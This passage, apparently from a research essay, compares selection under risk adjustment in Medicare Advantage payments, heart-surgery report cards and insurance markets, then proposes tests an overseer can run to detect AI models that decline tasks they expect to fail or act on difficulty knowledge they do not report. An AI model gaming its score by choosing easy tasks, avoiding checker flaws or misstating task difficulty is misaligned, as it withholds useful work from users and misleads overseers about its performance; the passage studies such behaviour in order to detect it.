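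An agent may have information about a case's difficulty that doesn't affect what it does, which makes it harder to judge whether the agent can act on that information. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) recovered human difficulty ratings from models' activations, and cites earlier work in which models predicted difficulty poorly when asked. A poor answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has no information about difficulty. But a signal in the activations doesn't prove that the model's choices depend on it, although further training could make them do so. Surgeons may also be unable to put everything they know about a case into words. *Surgical ineligibility and mortality among patients* (2014) notes that choices between surgery and stenting often rest on subtle clinical information.

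### When selection is legitimate

Agents sometimes improve results for everyone by acting on private knowledge. Braverman and Chassang distinguish legitimate from illegitimate selection by whether the agent has an advantage with the cases it picks. An insurer that enrols patients it can care for more cheaply than other insurers can will profit and lower total costs. An insurer can also profit by enrolling people who would be equally cheap anywhere, without lowering total costs. They propose a payment scheme that removes only the profit from illegitimate selection.

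By this standard, selecting on a is legitimate but selecting on d is not. Ben's move to the private plan meets the standard because the plan spends less on him and the government pays no more than it would have spent anyway. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the care he gives up was worth less than it cost.

The same distinction applies to a surgeon's referrals. Suppose the risk model gives each of three patients an 80% chance of survival, and any patient the surgeon declines goes to a colleague of average skill.

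| Patient | Average surgeon | This surgeon | d | a | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 70% | 70% | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Needs an operation this surgeon rarely does | 80% | 70% | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Very frail, but needs this surgeon's speciality | 65% | 75% | −15 | +10 | −5 |

All three patients would lower the surgeon's score, so a surgeon who cares only about the score refers them all. Referral raises the chance of survival by 10 points for the patient who needs the unfamiliar operation. It doesn't change the frail patient's chance, but it lowers the colleague's score instead of the surgeon's. It reduces the very frail patient's chance by 10 points, because the referring surgeon was the one best able to help.

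Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon who campaigned for hospitals to publish their results, said in 1913 that the surgeons who attempt "desperate operations" should be those with great skill and a secure reputation. Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*, recount this and cite evidence that New York's higher-risk bypass patients were to some extent reaching such surgeons in the late 1990s. For every 10-point rise in a patient's predicted risk of death, the surgeon's ratio of observed to expected deaths was lower by 0.034. The difference is small, and much of it reflected which hospital the patient went to. Shahian and colleagues also see a benefit in surgeons becoming readier to recognise a hopeless operation and spare the patient from it. Braverman and Chassang's test does not cover decisions not to operate, because in their model somebody always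 treats the patient.

A model that reports it cannot answer a question is in much the same position as the surgeon. If it has a 40% chance of being right and a human specialist has a 90% chance, handing the question over is legitimate. Lugoloobi and colleagues used this kind of knowledge to predict which of several models to send each problem to. On one set of mathematics problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

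If nobody else is available, the right choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, an attempt with a 40% chance of success has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In a programming task with reliable tests, the tests catch a failed attempt before it does damage, so a model that declines the task to protect its score deprives the user of a 40% chance of a working program.

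## What happened when Medicare and surgical report cards adjusted for risk

When an evaluator starts adjusting for risk, agents who act on private knowledge should stop avoiding cases that look hard on paper and start seeking cases that are easier than they look. Economists had a chance to test this prediction in 2004, when Medicare began to pay private plans more for members with recorded illnesses. New York and Pennsylvania allowed a similar but less direct test when they published heart surgeons' death rates in the early 1990s.

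### Medicare's new payment formula

Medicare pays private plans, known as Medicare Advantage, a fixed sum for each member. The sum should roughly match what that person would have cost in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. Before 2004, it depended mainly on the member's county, age, sex and a few similar facts. Brown and colleagues report that this formula explained about 1% of the variation in costs.

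The new formula added about seventy disease categories, which raised the figure to 11%. Each category is a yes or no, so a member with one claim for a disease counts the same as a member with a hundred. Medicare phased the formula in, giving it a weight of 30% in 2004, 50% in 2005, 75% in 2006 and 100% from 2007.

### How a better formula can raise overpayments

Brown and colleagues use an example of three equally common types of people to explain what might go wrong. The figures can be read as thousands of dollars a year.

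| | No recorded illness | Cancer in remission | Cancer under treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost of attracting the person | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Flat payment** | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Overpayment | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| Plan's profit | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| **Adjusted payment** | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Overpayment | 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| Plan's profit | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

At first the government pays the plan the average cost, (5 + 6 + 13)/3 = 8, for each member. A healthy member costs the plan 5 in care and 1 to attract, which leaves a profit of 2. A member in remission also costs less than 8 to treat, but the extra expense of finding such people uses up the gain. The plan therefore pursues healthy people.

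The government then adjusts for recorded illness. It pays 5 for a healthy person and (6 + 13)/2 = 9.5 for anyone with cancer. The plan no longer earns a surplus on healthy people, but it receives 3.5 more than the cost of care for each person in remission, so it recruits them instead. The overpayment per member rises from 3 to 3.5, even though the formula is more accurate. If the plan had kept its old members, the overpayment would have fallen to zero. The plan's profit falls from 2 to 1.5 because its new members are harder to attract.

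Adjustment raises the overpayment on each person the plan chooses to enrol, but this is consistent with the earlier result that a better risk model reduces the gain from selection. The variance in costs that the payment misses falls from 12.7 to 8.2. A plan that could select for free from one person of each type would gain 5 in total before adjustment and only 3.5 after it.

That increase depends on how much costs vary among the sick. If the two groups of cancer patients cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, the largest overpayment a plan can get after adjustment is 2.5, and the reform saves money. In Medicare, costs vary much more among sicker people, partly because costs cannot fall below zero. A plan receives only about $3,500 for someone with a risk score of 0.5 (the average is 1), so it cannot gain more than that. Among people with a score of 5, a plan that avoided just the costliest tenth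 would gain about $9,000 on each of the rest.

Thomas Scully, who from 2001 to 2003 ran the agency that administers Medicare, made the same point at a conference in 2011. He said that no insurer can make $8,000 on a patient for whom Medicare pays $8,000, so insurers now want to find a patient for whom it pays $50,000.

### Who joined the plans after 2004

Private plans did not have to report their members' costs, so Brown and colleagues studied people who had spent a full year in traditional Medicare, where the government had a record of every claim. They compared those who moved to a private plan the next year with those who stayed. Their data, from a national survey linked to Medicare's records, run from 1994 to 2006 and include about 73,000 observations, roughly 1,500 of them moves. They calculated everyone's risk score under the new formula, even for the years before Medicare used it.

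They used a method called difference-in-differences, which meant measuring the gap between movers and stayers before and after 2004 and attributing the change to the new formula. Trends that affect both groups, such as rising medical prices, cancel out. But they would wrongly attribute to the formula the effect of anything else that changed only the movers after 2003.

| Movers compared with stayers | Before 2004 | Change from 2004 |
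|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.31 lower | +0.11 |
| Yearly cost | $2,847 lower | −$173 |
| Yearly cost, given the risk score | $172 higher | −$1,218 |

Before 2004, the movers cost almost exactly what the new formula would have predicted for them. If the same sort of people had kept moving, the formula would have eliminated the overpayment on them. Instead, the movers' risk scores rose by about a third of the original gap while their costs relative to stayers hardly changed, so Medicare paid more for people who were no more expensive. The $1,218 figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about $30 to $2,400. When Brown and colleagues repeated the analysis for 2004 to 2006 alone, using Medicare's official scores instead of their own calculations, the movers cost $1,657 less than their scores predicted.

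People who have just moved into a plan are only a small part of its membership. For the other members, Brown and colleagues used deaths as a stand-in for costs, because Medicare records everyone's death and a death predicts a person's costs in that year better than the risk score does. Before 2004, plan members were 0.31 percentage points less likely to die in a given year than people in traditional Medicare with the same score under the old formula. From 2004, they were 0.92 points less likely to die than people in traditional Medicare with the same score under the new formula. The difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Brown and colleagues converted it into an extra overpayment of $317 per member per year.

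They also report that overpayments rose in total by about 9% of average spending, or $736 per member. More than half of that increase came from a general rise in payments to plans, unrelated to whom the plans enrolled. The data therefore give good reason to doubt that the new formula reduced overpayments, but much weaker reason to think that selection increased them.

Enrollment by sex offers evidence on whether the plans knew which people to look for. The formula put breast, prostate and colorectal cancer in a single category, although treating breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less than treating prostate cancer. After the change, women in this category became more likely to join private plans, and men did not. Brown and colleagues then divided the ten largest disease categories by sex. They found that from 2004, but not before, people in the groups that the formula overpaid for moved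 to private plans more often.

Patients have little reason to know how accurately Medicare pays for people like them, so their preferences do not easily explain this timing. Insurers have a reason to find out and the claims data to do it. They would have needed to know patients' sex and diseases, which Medicare already had on file. As in Braverman and Chassang's example, the insurers' advantage would have been knowing where the payer's predictions were wrong. Brown and colleagues could not establish how plans attracted these people, though they suspect targeted advertising.

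### How much insurers could gain

According to Brown and colleagues, insurers can predict at least 20% to 25% of the variation in costs, while the formula predicts 11%. That difference puts σ at about 0.30 to 0.37 standard deviations of cost. Under the 0.80σ rule for free selection, a plan's members would cost 0.24 to 0.30 standard deviations less than Medicare predicts. If the standard deviation were $10,000, the gap would be $2,400 to $3,000 per member per year.

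The rule assumes a normal distribution, and medical costs are far from normal. About 77% of people cost less than their scores predict, while a few cost enormously more. A plan in this position gains a modest amount on each of many members, and does so by avoiding a small number of very expensive ones. Whatever the shape of the distribution, if a share p of people are cheaper than predicted, the average gain on them cannot exceed

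σ√((1 − p)/p).

With p at 0.77, the limit is 0.55σ, or 0.16 to 0.20 standard deviations. This correction is rough, because the 77% refers to actual costs, including those due to bad luck, and the costs insurers can foresee may be less lopsided. A real plan would gain less than either calculation implies, because selecting enrollees costs money.

### Whether selection faded

Later studies disagreed about how much selection remained under the same formula. Brown and colleagues note that McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse (2012) found less selection in 2007 and 2008 than in 2004 to 2006. Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, write that research from the period suggested the reforms had largely solved the selection problem. But MedPAC examined everyone in the programme in 2007 and 2008 and found nearly as much selection as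 Brown and colleagues had found earlier.

If selection did fall, the cause may have been a general rise in Medicare's payments to plans rather than the formula. Between 2001 and 2003, a plan with average members would have received about 4% more than those members would have cost in traditional Medicare. By 2007 to 2009, it would have received 13% to 14% more. In the three-type example, if the government adds 20% to the adjusted payments, a plan that enrols only the person in remission makes 3.4, but a plan that enrols one person of each type makes 4.8 and spends nothing on selection. Plans may have stopped selecting members because almost anyone had become profitable. Enrolment did grow by 63%, from 6.8 million in 2006 to 11.1 million in 2010.

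### MedPAC's 2026 estimate

MedPAC expects selection to add 11%, or $57 billion, to plans' payments in 2026. It cannot observe what plan members would have cost in traditional Medicare, so it estimates the figure in stages.

MedPAC starts with Medicare Advantage members who had spent at least two full years in traditional Medicare before switching, about a quarter of all members in 2023. It compares their costs in the last year before the switch with those of people who stayed in traditional Medicare, adjusting for county and risk score. Unusually low costs tend not to last, so MedPAC then follows similar people who stayed to estimate how much the difference would have shrunk. Finally, it applies the results to all other members, after matching them to the switchers by the year they joined, whether they also had Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and whether they died within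 the next two years.

For 2023 this gave a ratio of 91%, meaning that members would have cost 9% less than predicted. The overpayment is this gap as a share of true cost, or about 10% (1/0.91 − 1). MedPAC's estimates for 2015 to 2023, when plans' share of Medicare grew steadily, all lie between 9% and 11%.

MedPAC also checks whether the result is plausible by looking at plans' bids, which show what they expect to spend on care. Without corrections for selection and for the fuller recording of diagnoses, the 2026 bids would imply that plans provide care for 28% less than traditional Medicare. With both corrections, the saving is 18%, much closer to the 12% to 16% found in recent studies.

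### The dispute over the estimate

The most detailed challenge comes from Bozzi and colleagues, who work for Humana, an insurer that sells these plans. They estimate that selection raised payments by only 4.9% to 5.8% a year between 2020 and 2022. They mainly object to the last stage of MedPAC's method, which applies findings from movers to the other two-thirds of members.

Bozzi and colleagues compared the groups rather than assuming they were alike, using records of the care that plans reported providing, priced at traditional Medicare's rates. For 2022, after dividing by average risk scores, movers cost $755 a month and other members $729. They infer that the corresponding figure for traditional Medicare was $782. Both groups therefore cost less than people in traditional Medicare with the same risk scores, but the difference was smaller than MedPAC estimates.

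These records mix selection with what plans do after people join, such as restricting which doctors members can see. Bozzi and colleagues try to correct for this, but their estimate rose by 2.6 to 3.4 percentage points when they removed their adjustments for type of plan and geography. They also left out people new to Medicare, among whom two studies cited by MedPAC found more selection than among movers. When they tried to reproduce MedPAC's method, they got 8.2% to 8.8%, lower than any figure MedPAC has published for those years, so part of the disagreement arises before the disputed stage.

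One of their criticisms does not depend on the plans' records. When they followed MedPAC's approach but also matched members by age, the estimate for 2022 fell from 8.6% to 5.6%. Members who had not moved from traditional Medicare tended to be younger, and younger members cost more relative to their risk scores, especially near the end of life. This is a good reason to suspect MedPAC's figure is somewhat too high.

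Lieberman and Ginsburg's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (Health Affairs Forefront, 2026) reviews two reports, supported by insurers' trade associations, that dispute MedPAC's findings. The consulting firm FTI objects that MedPAC infers members' costs from traditional Medicare without using plans' own data. The data company Inovalon concludes that plans attract people who cost more than average for their risk scores. Lieberman and Ginsburg reply that Inovalon studied only 10,287 people who joined plans at around 65 after three years of continuous insurance, a group not typical of the plans' 35 million members. Neither reviewer is neutral, since Ginsburg was MedPAC's vice chair and both worked on research that FTI criticises. Two sitting and two former commissioners also rejected MedPAC's estimate in 2024.

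Excluding Inovalon's result, the estimates range from about 5% to the 14.4% that Bozzi and colleagues attribute to University of Southern California researchers. All of them imply billions of dollars a year, but none measures what plans know. A plan profits when people who seldom see a doctor choose to join, even if it can't identify them, so MedPAC's 11% could arise without plans knowing anything about individual enrollees.

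The figure also does not set an upper limit on what plans know, because the duty to accept all applicants may stop them from using that knowledge. The shift that Brown and colleagues found after 2004 is better evidence of plans' behaviour, since people's habits do not change when Medicare revises a formula.

### Report cards on heart surgery

New York began publishing each hospital's risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Dranove and colleagues studied the effects using Medicare's records of nearly 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients and about 970,000 elderly bypass patients between 1987 and 1994. They measured how ill patients already were by the cost of each patient's hospital care in the previous year, then compared the trend in this measure in the two states with the trend elsewhere.

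Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier, but heart attack patients did not. A general improvement in health should have affected both groups. Surgeons' choice of patients would affect only the bypass group, because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack.

| Change in previous year's hospital costs, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey |
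|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |

After allowing for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimate that report cards lowered the average level of illness among patients given a bypass by 4% to 5% on this measure. Heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of 13.1%, but the whole increase was among those who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients had no more bypasses than before. Their rate of angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery from inside with a balloon, fell by at least 1.5 percentage points from a base of 8.8%.

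Among bypass patients, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to healthier patients, because heart attack patients, whom surgeons could not select, did no better overall. Earlier researchers had seen similar falls and credited report cards with improving surgery. Heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before did worse. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, and the average rate for all heart attack patients was about 9%. It is unclear whether more of them died, because their death rate rose by 0.8 points if the New York report cards are assumed to have taken effect in 1993, but did not rise if the assumed date is 1991.

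Some of the change may have been beneficial. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals stayed about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals became much healthier. This sorting is legitimate if teaching hospitals are better at difficult operations. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards did more harm than good in their first few years. When they compare the two states only with neighbouring states, the increase in hospital spending is no longer statistically significant, but the rise in heart failure among sicker patients remains.

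The study by Dranove and colleagues is weaker evidence of residual selection than the Medicare study. Dranove and colleagues measured how ill patients were, but not whether they were less ill than the states' risk models implied, whereas Brown and colleagues compared people's costs with those the payment formula predicted. The surgical study shows that surgeons responded to scoring by changing which patients they operated on, but it cannot distinguish the effect of their private knowledge from that of their fear of bad luck or their doubts about the formula.

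Chen (2008), in *Why Are Health Care Report Cards So Bad (Good)?*, questions whether it shows even that much. In Chen's model, report cards reveal who the best surgeons are, and healthy patients as well as sick ones then seek them out. The average surgical patient can become healthier even though no surgeon turns anyone away. Chen also objects that a single estimate for all the years after publication combines an early period, when surgeons are trying to build a reputation, with a later one, when everyone knows who is good. The estimate would largely miss any benefits of the later period.

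Chen's alternative explanation depends on patients acting on the report cards, but the surveys Chen cites suggest that few did. In Pennsylvania in 1995, 82% of cardiologists knew of the report cards, but fewer than 10% discussed them with more than a tenth of their bypass patients. Among the cardiologists, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for high-risk patients, and 63% of surgeons said they were less willing to operate on them. After New York began publishing report cards, the number of its patients who transferred to the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio rose by 31%, and they were generally sicker than those from other states. Chen's model also allows for selection, because when referring doctors send the sickest patients to the best surgeon, that surgeon may have to turn some away to avoid looking mediocre.

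The objection about timing is harder to dismiss, because Dranove and colleagues had at most four years of data after publication. They accept that the long-run effects could be positive if weak surgeons improve or give up bypass surgery. They also suspect that part of the problem was scoring an operation that surgeons can decline to perform, and suggest scoring hospitals on everyone who arrives with a given illness. In California and Wisconsin, which published death rates by illness in this period, they found no robust sign that bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 points relative to other states. The comparison is only suggestive, because those report cards used cruder data and California's began in the last year of the study.

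## How to test whether an agent knows more than the risk model

Dranove and colleagues could see that surgeons changed which patients they operated on, but not what the surgeons knew about those patients. To measure private knowledge directly, a researcher needs three things for each case: the risk model's prediction, some record of what the agent expected, and the result. The agent has incremental information if its expectation and the model's prediction together forecast results better than the prediction alone. An agent with incremental information can select against the risk model even if its own predictions are less accurate than the model's.

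### Predicting better and adding information

Suppose 60% of a hospital's operations succeed. Half the patients are in good condition according to their records, which raises their chance of success by 20 points, and half are in poor condition, which lowers it by 20. Half of each group are frail, which nobody records. Frail patients are 10 points less likely to have a successful operation, and the rest are 10 points more likely. The risk model uses only the recorded condition. As an extreme case, suppose the surgeon ignores the records and judges patients only by frailty.

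| Forecaster | Forecasts of success | Variance in results explained | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 80% or 40% | 17% | 0.71 |
| Surgeon | 70% or 50% | 4% | 0.60 |
| Both together | 90%, 70%, 50% or 30% | 21% | 0.76 |

The surgeon predicts outcomes far less accurately than the risk model. But if the surgeon declines every frail patient, operations on the remaining patients will succeed 10 percentage points more often than the model predicts, so the surgeon will score +10 for work of ordinary quality.

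The last column gives the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, a standard measure in medical studies. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a better chance to a randomly chosen patient whose operation succeeded than to a randomly chosen patient whose operation failed, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, and only the order of the forecasts affects the score, not their size. The curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of successes wrongly flagged, at every possible cut-off for calling a patient high-risk.

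If an agent predicts better than a risk model that makes good use of the recorded features, the agent must have some other information. Better predictions are therefore good evidence of private knowledge, but failing to beat the model is hardly any evidence against it. An agent can also predict well without private knowledge, by reading the same records that the risk model uses. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared predictions from activations with predictions from a problem's length.

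### Surgeons compared with risk scores

Risk tools usually predict death better than surgeons do. Dilaver, Gwilym and colleagues (2019) reviewed 27 studies covering 20,898 patients in *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes*. Risk tools had a larger area under the curve for death than surgeons in six of the seven studies that compared the two, and surgeons overestimated the death rate in all but one of the studies that examined it. For complications in general, surgeons outperformed the tools in three of five comparisons.

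These comparisons do not show whether the surgeons knew anything that the tools omitted. The studies also included only patients who had an operation. If surgeons had already turned away the patients they thought most likely to die, the studies would have excluded the cases where private knowledge mattered most.

The review offers some evidence that surgeons learn about a case during the operation. Five studies compared surgeons' predictions just before and just after operating, and in four of them the later predictions were better, though some of the improvements were small. In one study, 6.3% of the patients whose estimated risk had risen significantly by the end of the operation later died, compared with 2.4% of the others.

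In a larger study, *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality*, Wong, Harris and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether clinicians add information to a risk tool. They collected data on 22,631 patients who had surgery during one week at 274 hospitals in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Before each operation, the clinical team put the patient's risk of dying within 30 days into one of six bands, from under 1% to over 50%. The teams relied on judgement alone for 17,845 patients, and 188 of them died.

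Among those patients, the clinicians' estimates had an area under the curve of 0.89. The best of three risk tools, the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), had an area of 0.90, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A formula that combined the clinicians' estimates with SORT reached 0.92, significantly better than either alone. If every patient who died is paired with every patient who survived, SORT gives the survivor the higher risk in about 10% of the pairs, and the combined formula does so in about 8%. The clinicians did not outperform SORT, but the improvement from adding their estimates shows that they had information SORT lacked.

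It is harder to say how much of that information was private. The clinicians could see both the patient and the recorded risk factors, and SORT has only eight inputs even with the clinician's estimate added, while a well-known American calculator has 21. Some of what the clinicians added, such as a history of heart failure, may therefore have been on file already, and a fuller risk model could have used it. Wong and colleagues think clinicians probably also considered things nobody had measured, including frailty, the severity of other illnesses and the technical difficulty of the operation.

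The combined formula makes the clinicians look better informed than they were. Among patients with the same SORT prediction, its coefficients put the odds of death about 22 times as high in the clinicians' 5–10% band as in their lowest band. But the formula adds SORT's prediction as a plain percentage, so a rise from 0.5% to 5% increases the odds of death by only a fifth, when an accurate prediction would imply a tenfold increase. The coefficients for the clinicians' bands therefore include much of the increase that SORT had already predicted. The areas under the curve are safer evidence, because SORT ranks patients in the same order whatever scale its predictions are on.

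### Three tests from insurance

Economists have long tested whether insurance customers know more about their own risk than their insurer does. Here the customer is the agent, the insurer is the evaluator, the pricing formula is the risk model, and the result is whether the customer suffers the loss that the policy covers. Researchers check whether some fact about customers predicts losses among those the insurer treats as identical. They have used customers' choices, facts the insurer leaves out of its prices, and customers' own estimates of their risk.

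**Choices.** Drivers who know that they are riskier than their price implies should buy fuller cover. If so, among drivers with the same priced features, those with fuller cover should have more accidents. Chiappori and Salanie (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, turned this into a general test. Chiappori (1999), in *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance*, writes the case of no private knowledge as

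P(y | x, z) = P(y | x),

where y is whether the driver has an accident, x is the set of priced features and z is the driver's choice of contract. One way to check this is to predict both the choice and the accident from x, and see whether the errors in the two predictions are correlated. Another is to sort drivers into cells with identical features and see whether cover and accidents are related within each cell.

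Chiappori and Salanie applied both methods to inexperienced French drivers. They chose this group because insurers know experienced drivers' accident histories, and a researcher without those records could mistake the insurer's knowledge for the driver's private knowledge. They found no evidence that drivers with fuller cover had more accidents than their recorded characteristics predicted.

That does not prove that the drivers knew nothing. Cautious people may buy more insurance and also drive more carefully, which would offset any tendency of risky drivers to buy fuller cover. In *Does Private Information Influence Automobile Insurance Purchase Decisions?*, Sloan, Robinson and Eldred found that drivers who thought themselves more likely to have an accident did have more accidents, after accounting for the factors insurers use. A positive result in the choice test can also mislead. People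 with full cover have less reason to drive carefully, so they could have more accidents even if they knew nothing special about their risk when they bought the policy.

**Unused facts.** In *Testing for Adverse Selection with "Unused Observables"*, Finkelstein and Poterba (2006) looked for facts that an insurer had on file but did not use to set prices. They studied 52,824 British customers who had bought annuities, which pay an income for life, so they cost the insurer more the longer the customer lives. The company set its prices by age and sex, but it also had each customer's postcode, which Finkelstein and Poterba linked to census data on districts of about 9,000 people.

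They estimated that a 65-year-old man from a district with average education had a 10.7% chance of dying within five years. If the share of educated people in his district was one standard deviation above average, his chance was 9.7%. People from better-educated districts also bought slightly larger annuities. Both findings matter because a fact that predicts how long customers live, but not what they buy, would not lead longer-lived customers to buy larger annuities. These customers may have bought more only because they were more cautious, but the insurer would still have lost money.

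The main advantage of looking for unused facts is that a positive result identifies something the evaluator can add to its risk model. British insurers, for example, later began to use postcodes in their prices. A negative result is only weak evidence that the agent knows no more than the risk model, because the researcher may not have had the right fact to test.

The most direct method is to ask agents how likely an outcome is. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, used a long-running survey that asked older Americans for the percentage chance of events such as moving to a nursing home within five years. Later rounds of the survey showed whether the events had happened. For long-term care, disability and life insurance, Hendren tested whether people's answers predicted these events after controlling for the facts insurers use to set prices.

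The answers predicted losses among people whom insurers would refuse to cover, such as stroke patients applying for long-term care insurance. In that market, 22.5% of the people insurers would refuse entered a nursing home within five years. Compared with a randomly chosen member of this group, people with the same recorded features but a higher predicted risk were on average at least 3.6 percentage points more likely to enter one. Among people who could buy insurance, Hendren detected no private knowledge in any of the three markets. Hendren's explanation is that people can be sick in many ways but healthy in only one. An evaluator who tests only ordinary cases could therefore miss private knowledge about the hard ones.

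People's answers bunched at 0, 50 and 100, so they were poor estimates if taken literally. Hendren's test does not need accurate estimates, because the researcher learns from the data how answers relate to losses. It would have given the same result if everyone had stated the chance of avoiding the event instead. But careless answers obscure some of what people know, so the 3.6 points are a minimum.

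### A procedure for AI models

An overseer can adapt these tests to an AI model that does programming tasks, for example. The overseer should first use earlier tasks to estimate the risk model, which turns each task's recorded features into a predicted probability of success, p. The overseer should then keep the risk model unchanged during the test, because they might otherwise adjust it, even unintentionally, after seeing which difficulty signals work.

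The overseer then records the AI model's difficulty signal before the attempt begins. The signal could be a stated probability of success or a measurement of the model's activations. An estimate made afterwards would partly reflect how the attempt had gone, like the estimates surgeons made after operating. If the model can hand back a task partway through, the overseer should record the signal again at that point.

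Wong and colleagues warn that estimating a patient's risk may lead clinicians to take steps that reduce it, which changes the result they were trying to predict. This problem is easier to avoid with AI models than with surgeons, because an overseer can ask one copy of the model to estimate the risk and give the task to another copy that was not asked for an estimate. The second copy should attempt every task in the test, including those the first copy predicted it would fail.

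With the results in hand, the overseer fits two formulas on one set of tasks:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b·ln(p/(1 − p))

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b·ln(p/(1 − p)) + c·s

Here q is the new forecast of success and s is the difficulty signal. The numbers a, b and c are estimated separately for each formula. Both formulas use the logarithm of the odds for p, which avoids the problem with SORT's percentages. The overseer then compares the two forecasts on held-out tasks, which were not used in the fitting, because even a meaningless signal will seem to improve the forecast slightly on the tasks used to fit it.

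A useful measure for the comparison is the squared error, (y − q)², averaged over the held-out tasks. If both forecasts are accurate, the signal reduces this error by σ², the knowledge gap. In the example of the frail patients, the risk model alone has an average squared error of 0.20, and adding the surgeon's signal lowers it to 0.19. The gap is 0.01, so σ is 0.1, or 10 points, which is what the surgeon gained by declining frail patients. The area under the curve rises from 0.71 to 0.76, but that increase doesn't convert directly to points of score.

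A smaller gap takes more tasks to detect. Detecting the frailty signal at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 150 held-out tasks. Detecting a weak signal that explains an extra 1% of the variance would take about 800. The overseer can reduce the role of luck by having several copies of the model attempt each task, which a hospital can't do with a patient. But repeated attempts don't replace additional tasks, because they only provide evidence about the task being repeated.

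The overseer should then repeat the analysis using the model's choices to opt out. One copy of the model sees each task and decides whether to accept it, under the same scoring rules as in its normal work. The signal s is now 1 if the copy accepts and 0 if it declines. A second copy, which cannot decline, attempts all the tasks, because a declined task would otherwise have no result. Car insurance does not need this step, because drivers can have accidents whatever cover they choose.

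Suppose the first copy accepts 700 of 1,000 tasks. The second copy's success rate is 3 points above the risk model's prediction on those 700 and 7 points below it on the other 300. Its work is average, since it does as well as predicted over all 1,000 tasks, but an overseer who saw results only for the accepted tasks would score it +3. With success rates near 60%, the 10-point difference between accepted and declined tasks is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

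If either analysis finds a gap, the overseer can look for its source as Finkelstein and Poterba did. The logs may contain facts that the risk model leaves out, such as the age of the code or the number of files a task involves. Any fact that predicts both the agent's choices and its results is a good candidate to add to the risk model.

### What can mislead the test

A weak risk model can make recorded information look like private knowledge. Chiappori describes an early study by Puelz and Snow, who found that drivers in the US state of Georgia with more accidents had chosen fuller cover, even after adjustment for their recorded features. Dionne, Gouriéroux and Vanasse then added each driver's probability of an accident, predicted from the recorded features alone, and found that drivers' actual accidents no longer had a significant relationship with their choice of cover. The simpler formula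 had apparently missed some of what the recorded features implied, and this looked like something only the drivers knew.

Which risk model an overseer should test against depends on the purpose of the test. An AI model can exploit any error in the formula that determines its score, including errors the overseer could correct with data already on file. To find out how vulnerable the current score is, the overseer should use the current formula's predictions without re-estimating a and b. To find out how much private knowledge would remain under a better formula, the overseer should first build the best one available. A signal that adds a lot to the current formula but almost nothing to the better one is a reason to change formulas.

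Adding features to the risk model usually leaves less for the signal to explain, but Hendren points out that it can also leave more. For example, an AI model might rate each task as easy or hard compared with others of its type. Those ratings could be only weakly related to success across a mixture of types, but strongly related once the risk model accounts for type.

Random errors in recorded results make the knowledge gap look smaller. If an automatic checker gives the wrong verdict on a random tenth of attempts, all differences in success rates shrink by a fifth and the measured knowledge gap shrinks by 36%. Errors that follow a pattern make the gap look larger. For example, suppose the checker rejects correct programs whenever they print results in an unusual format. A model that recognises these tasks in advance can avoid them, and its choices will predict its score even though the tasks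 are no harder than others. This counts as private knowledge because it concerns the result the overseer records, but the remedy is to repair the checker.

The choice of test tasks also matters. If every task has the same chance of success, no signal can predict which attempts will succeed, and a negative result can't be extended to more varied work. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the clinicians' area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.85 when the comparison was limited to higher-risk patients, who differ less from one another. If the tasks vary in difficulty but each is equally hard for every AI model, the overseer can learn how hard each task is from other models' results, and the test will not show whether a model knows its own particular strengths. To test for that, the overseer needs a set of tasks in which models with similar overall success rates fail on different ones.

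Finally, a model may act on knowledge it does not report. If the billing model described earlier denied that refund questions are hard, its choices would add a good deal to the risk model's predictions but its statements would add nothing. Conversely, a model may give informative estimates but accept every task. Statements are also unreliable if the model benefits from making tasks look hard, so an overseer who wants to use them in scoring may first have to reward accurate estimates.

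An agent's choices can also hide what it knows, much as caution may hide what drivers know. Suppose a model declines some tasks because they are hard and others because they involve personal data, and the tasks with personal data happen to be easy. The tasks it accepts may then be no easier on average than those it declines, and the choice test will not detect its knowledge. If the overseer records whether each task involves personal data and analyses the two groups separately, the results will show that the model avoids hard tasks.

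## What AI models know about which tasks they will fail

The easiest difficulty signal for an overseer to collect from an AI model is the model's own estimate of its chance of success. A model can use such estimates for cream-skimming even if they are far too high on average, as long as they help to rank tasks that the risk model rates the same. Several recent studies measure how well models predict their own failures, and some also check whether another model could have predicted them.

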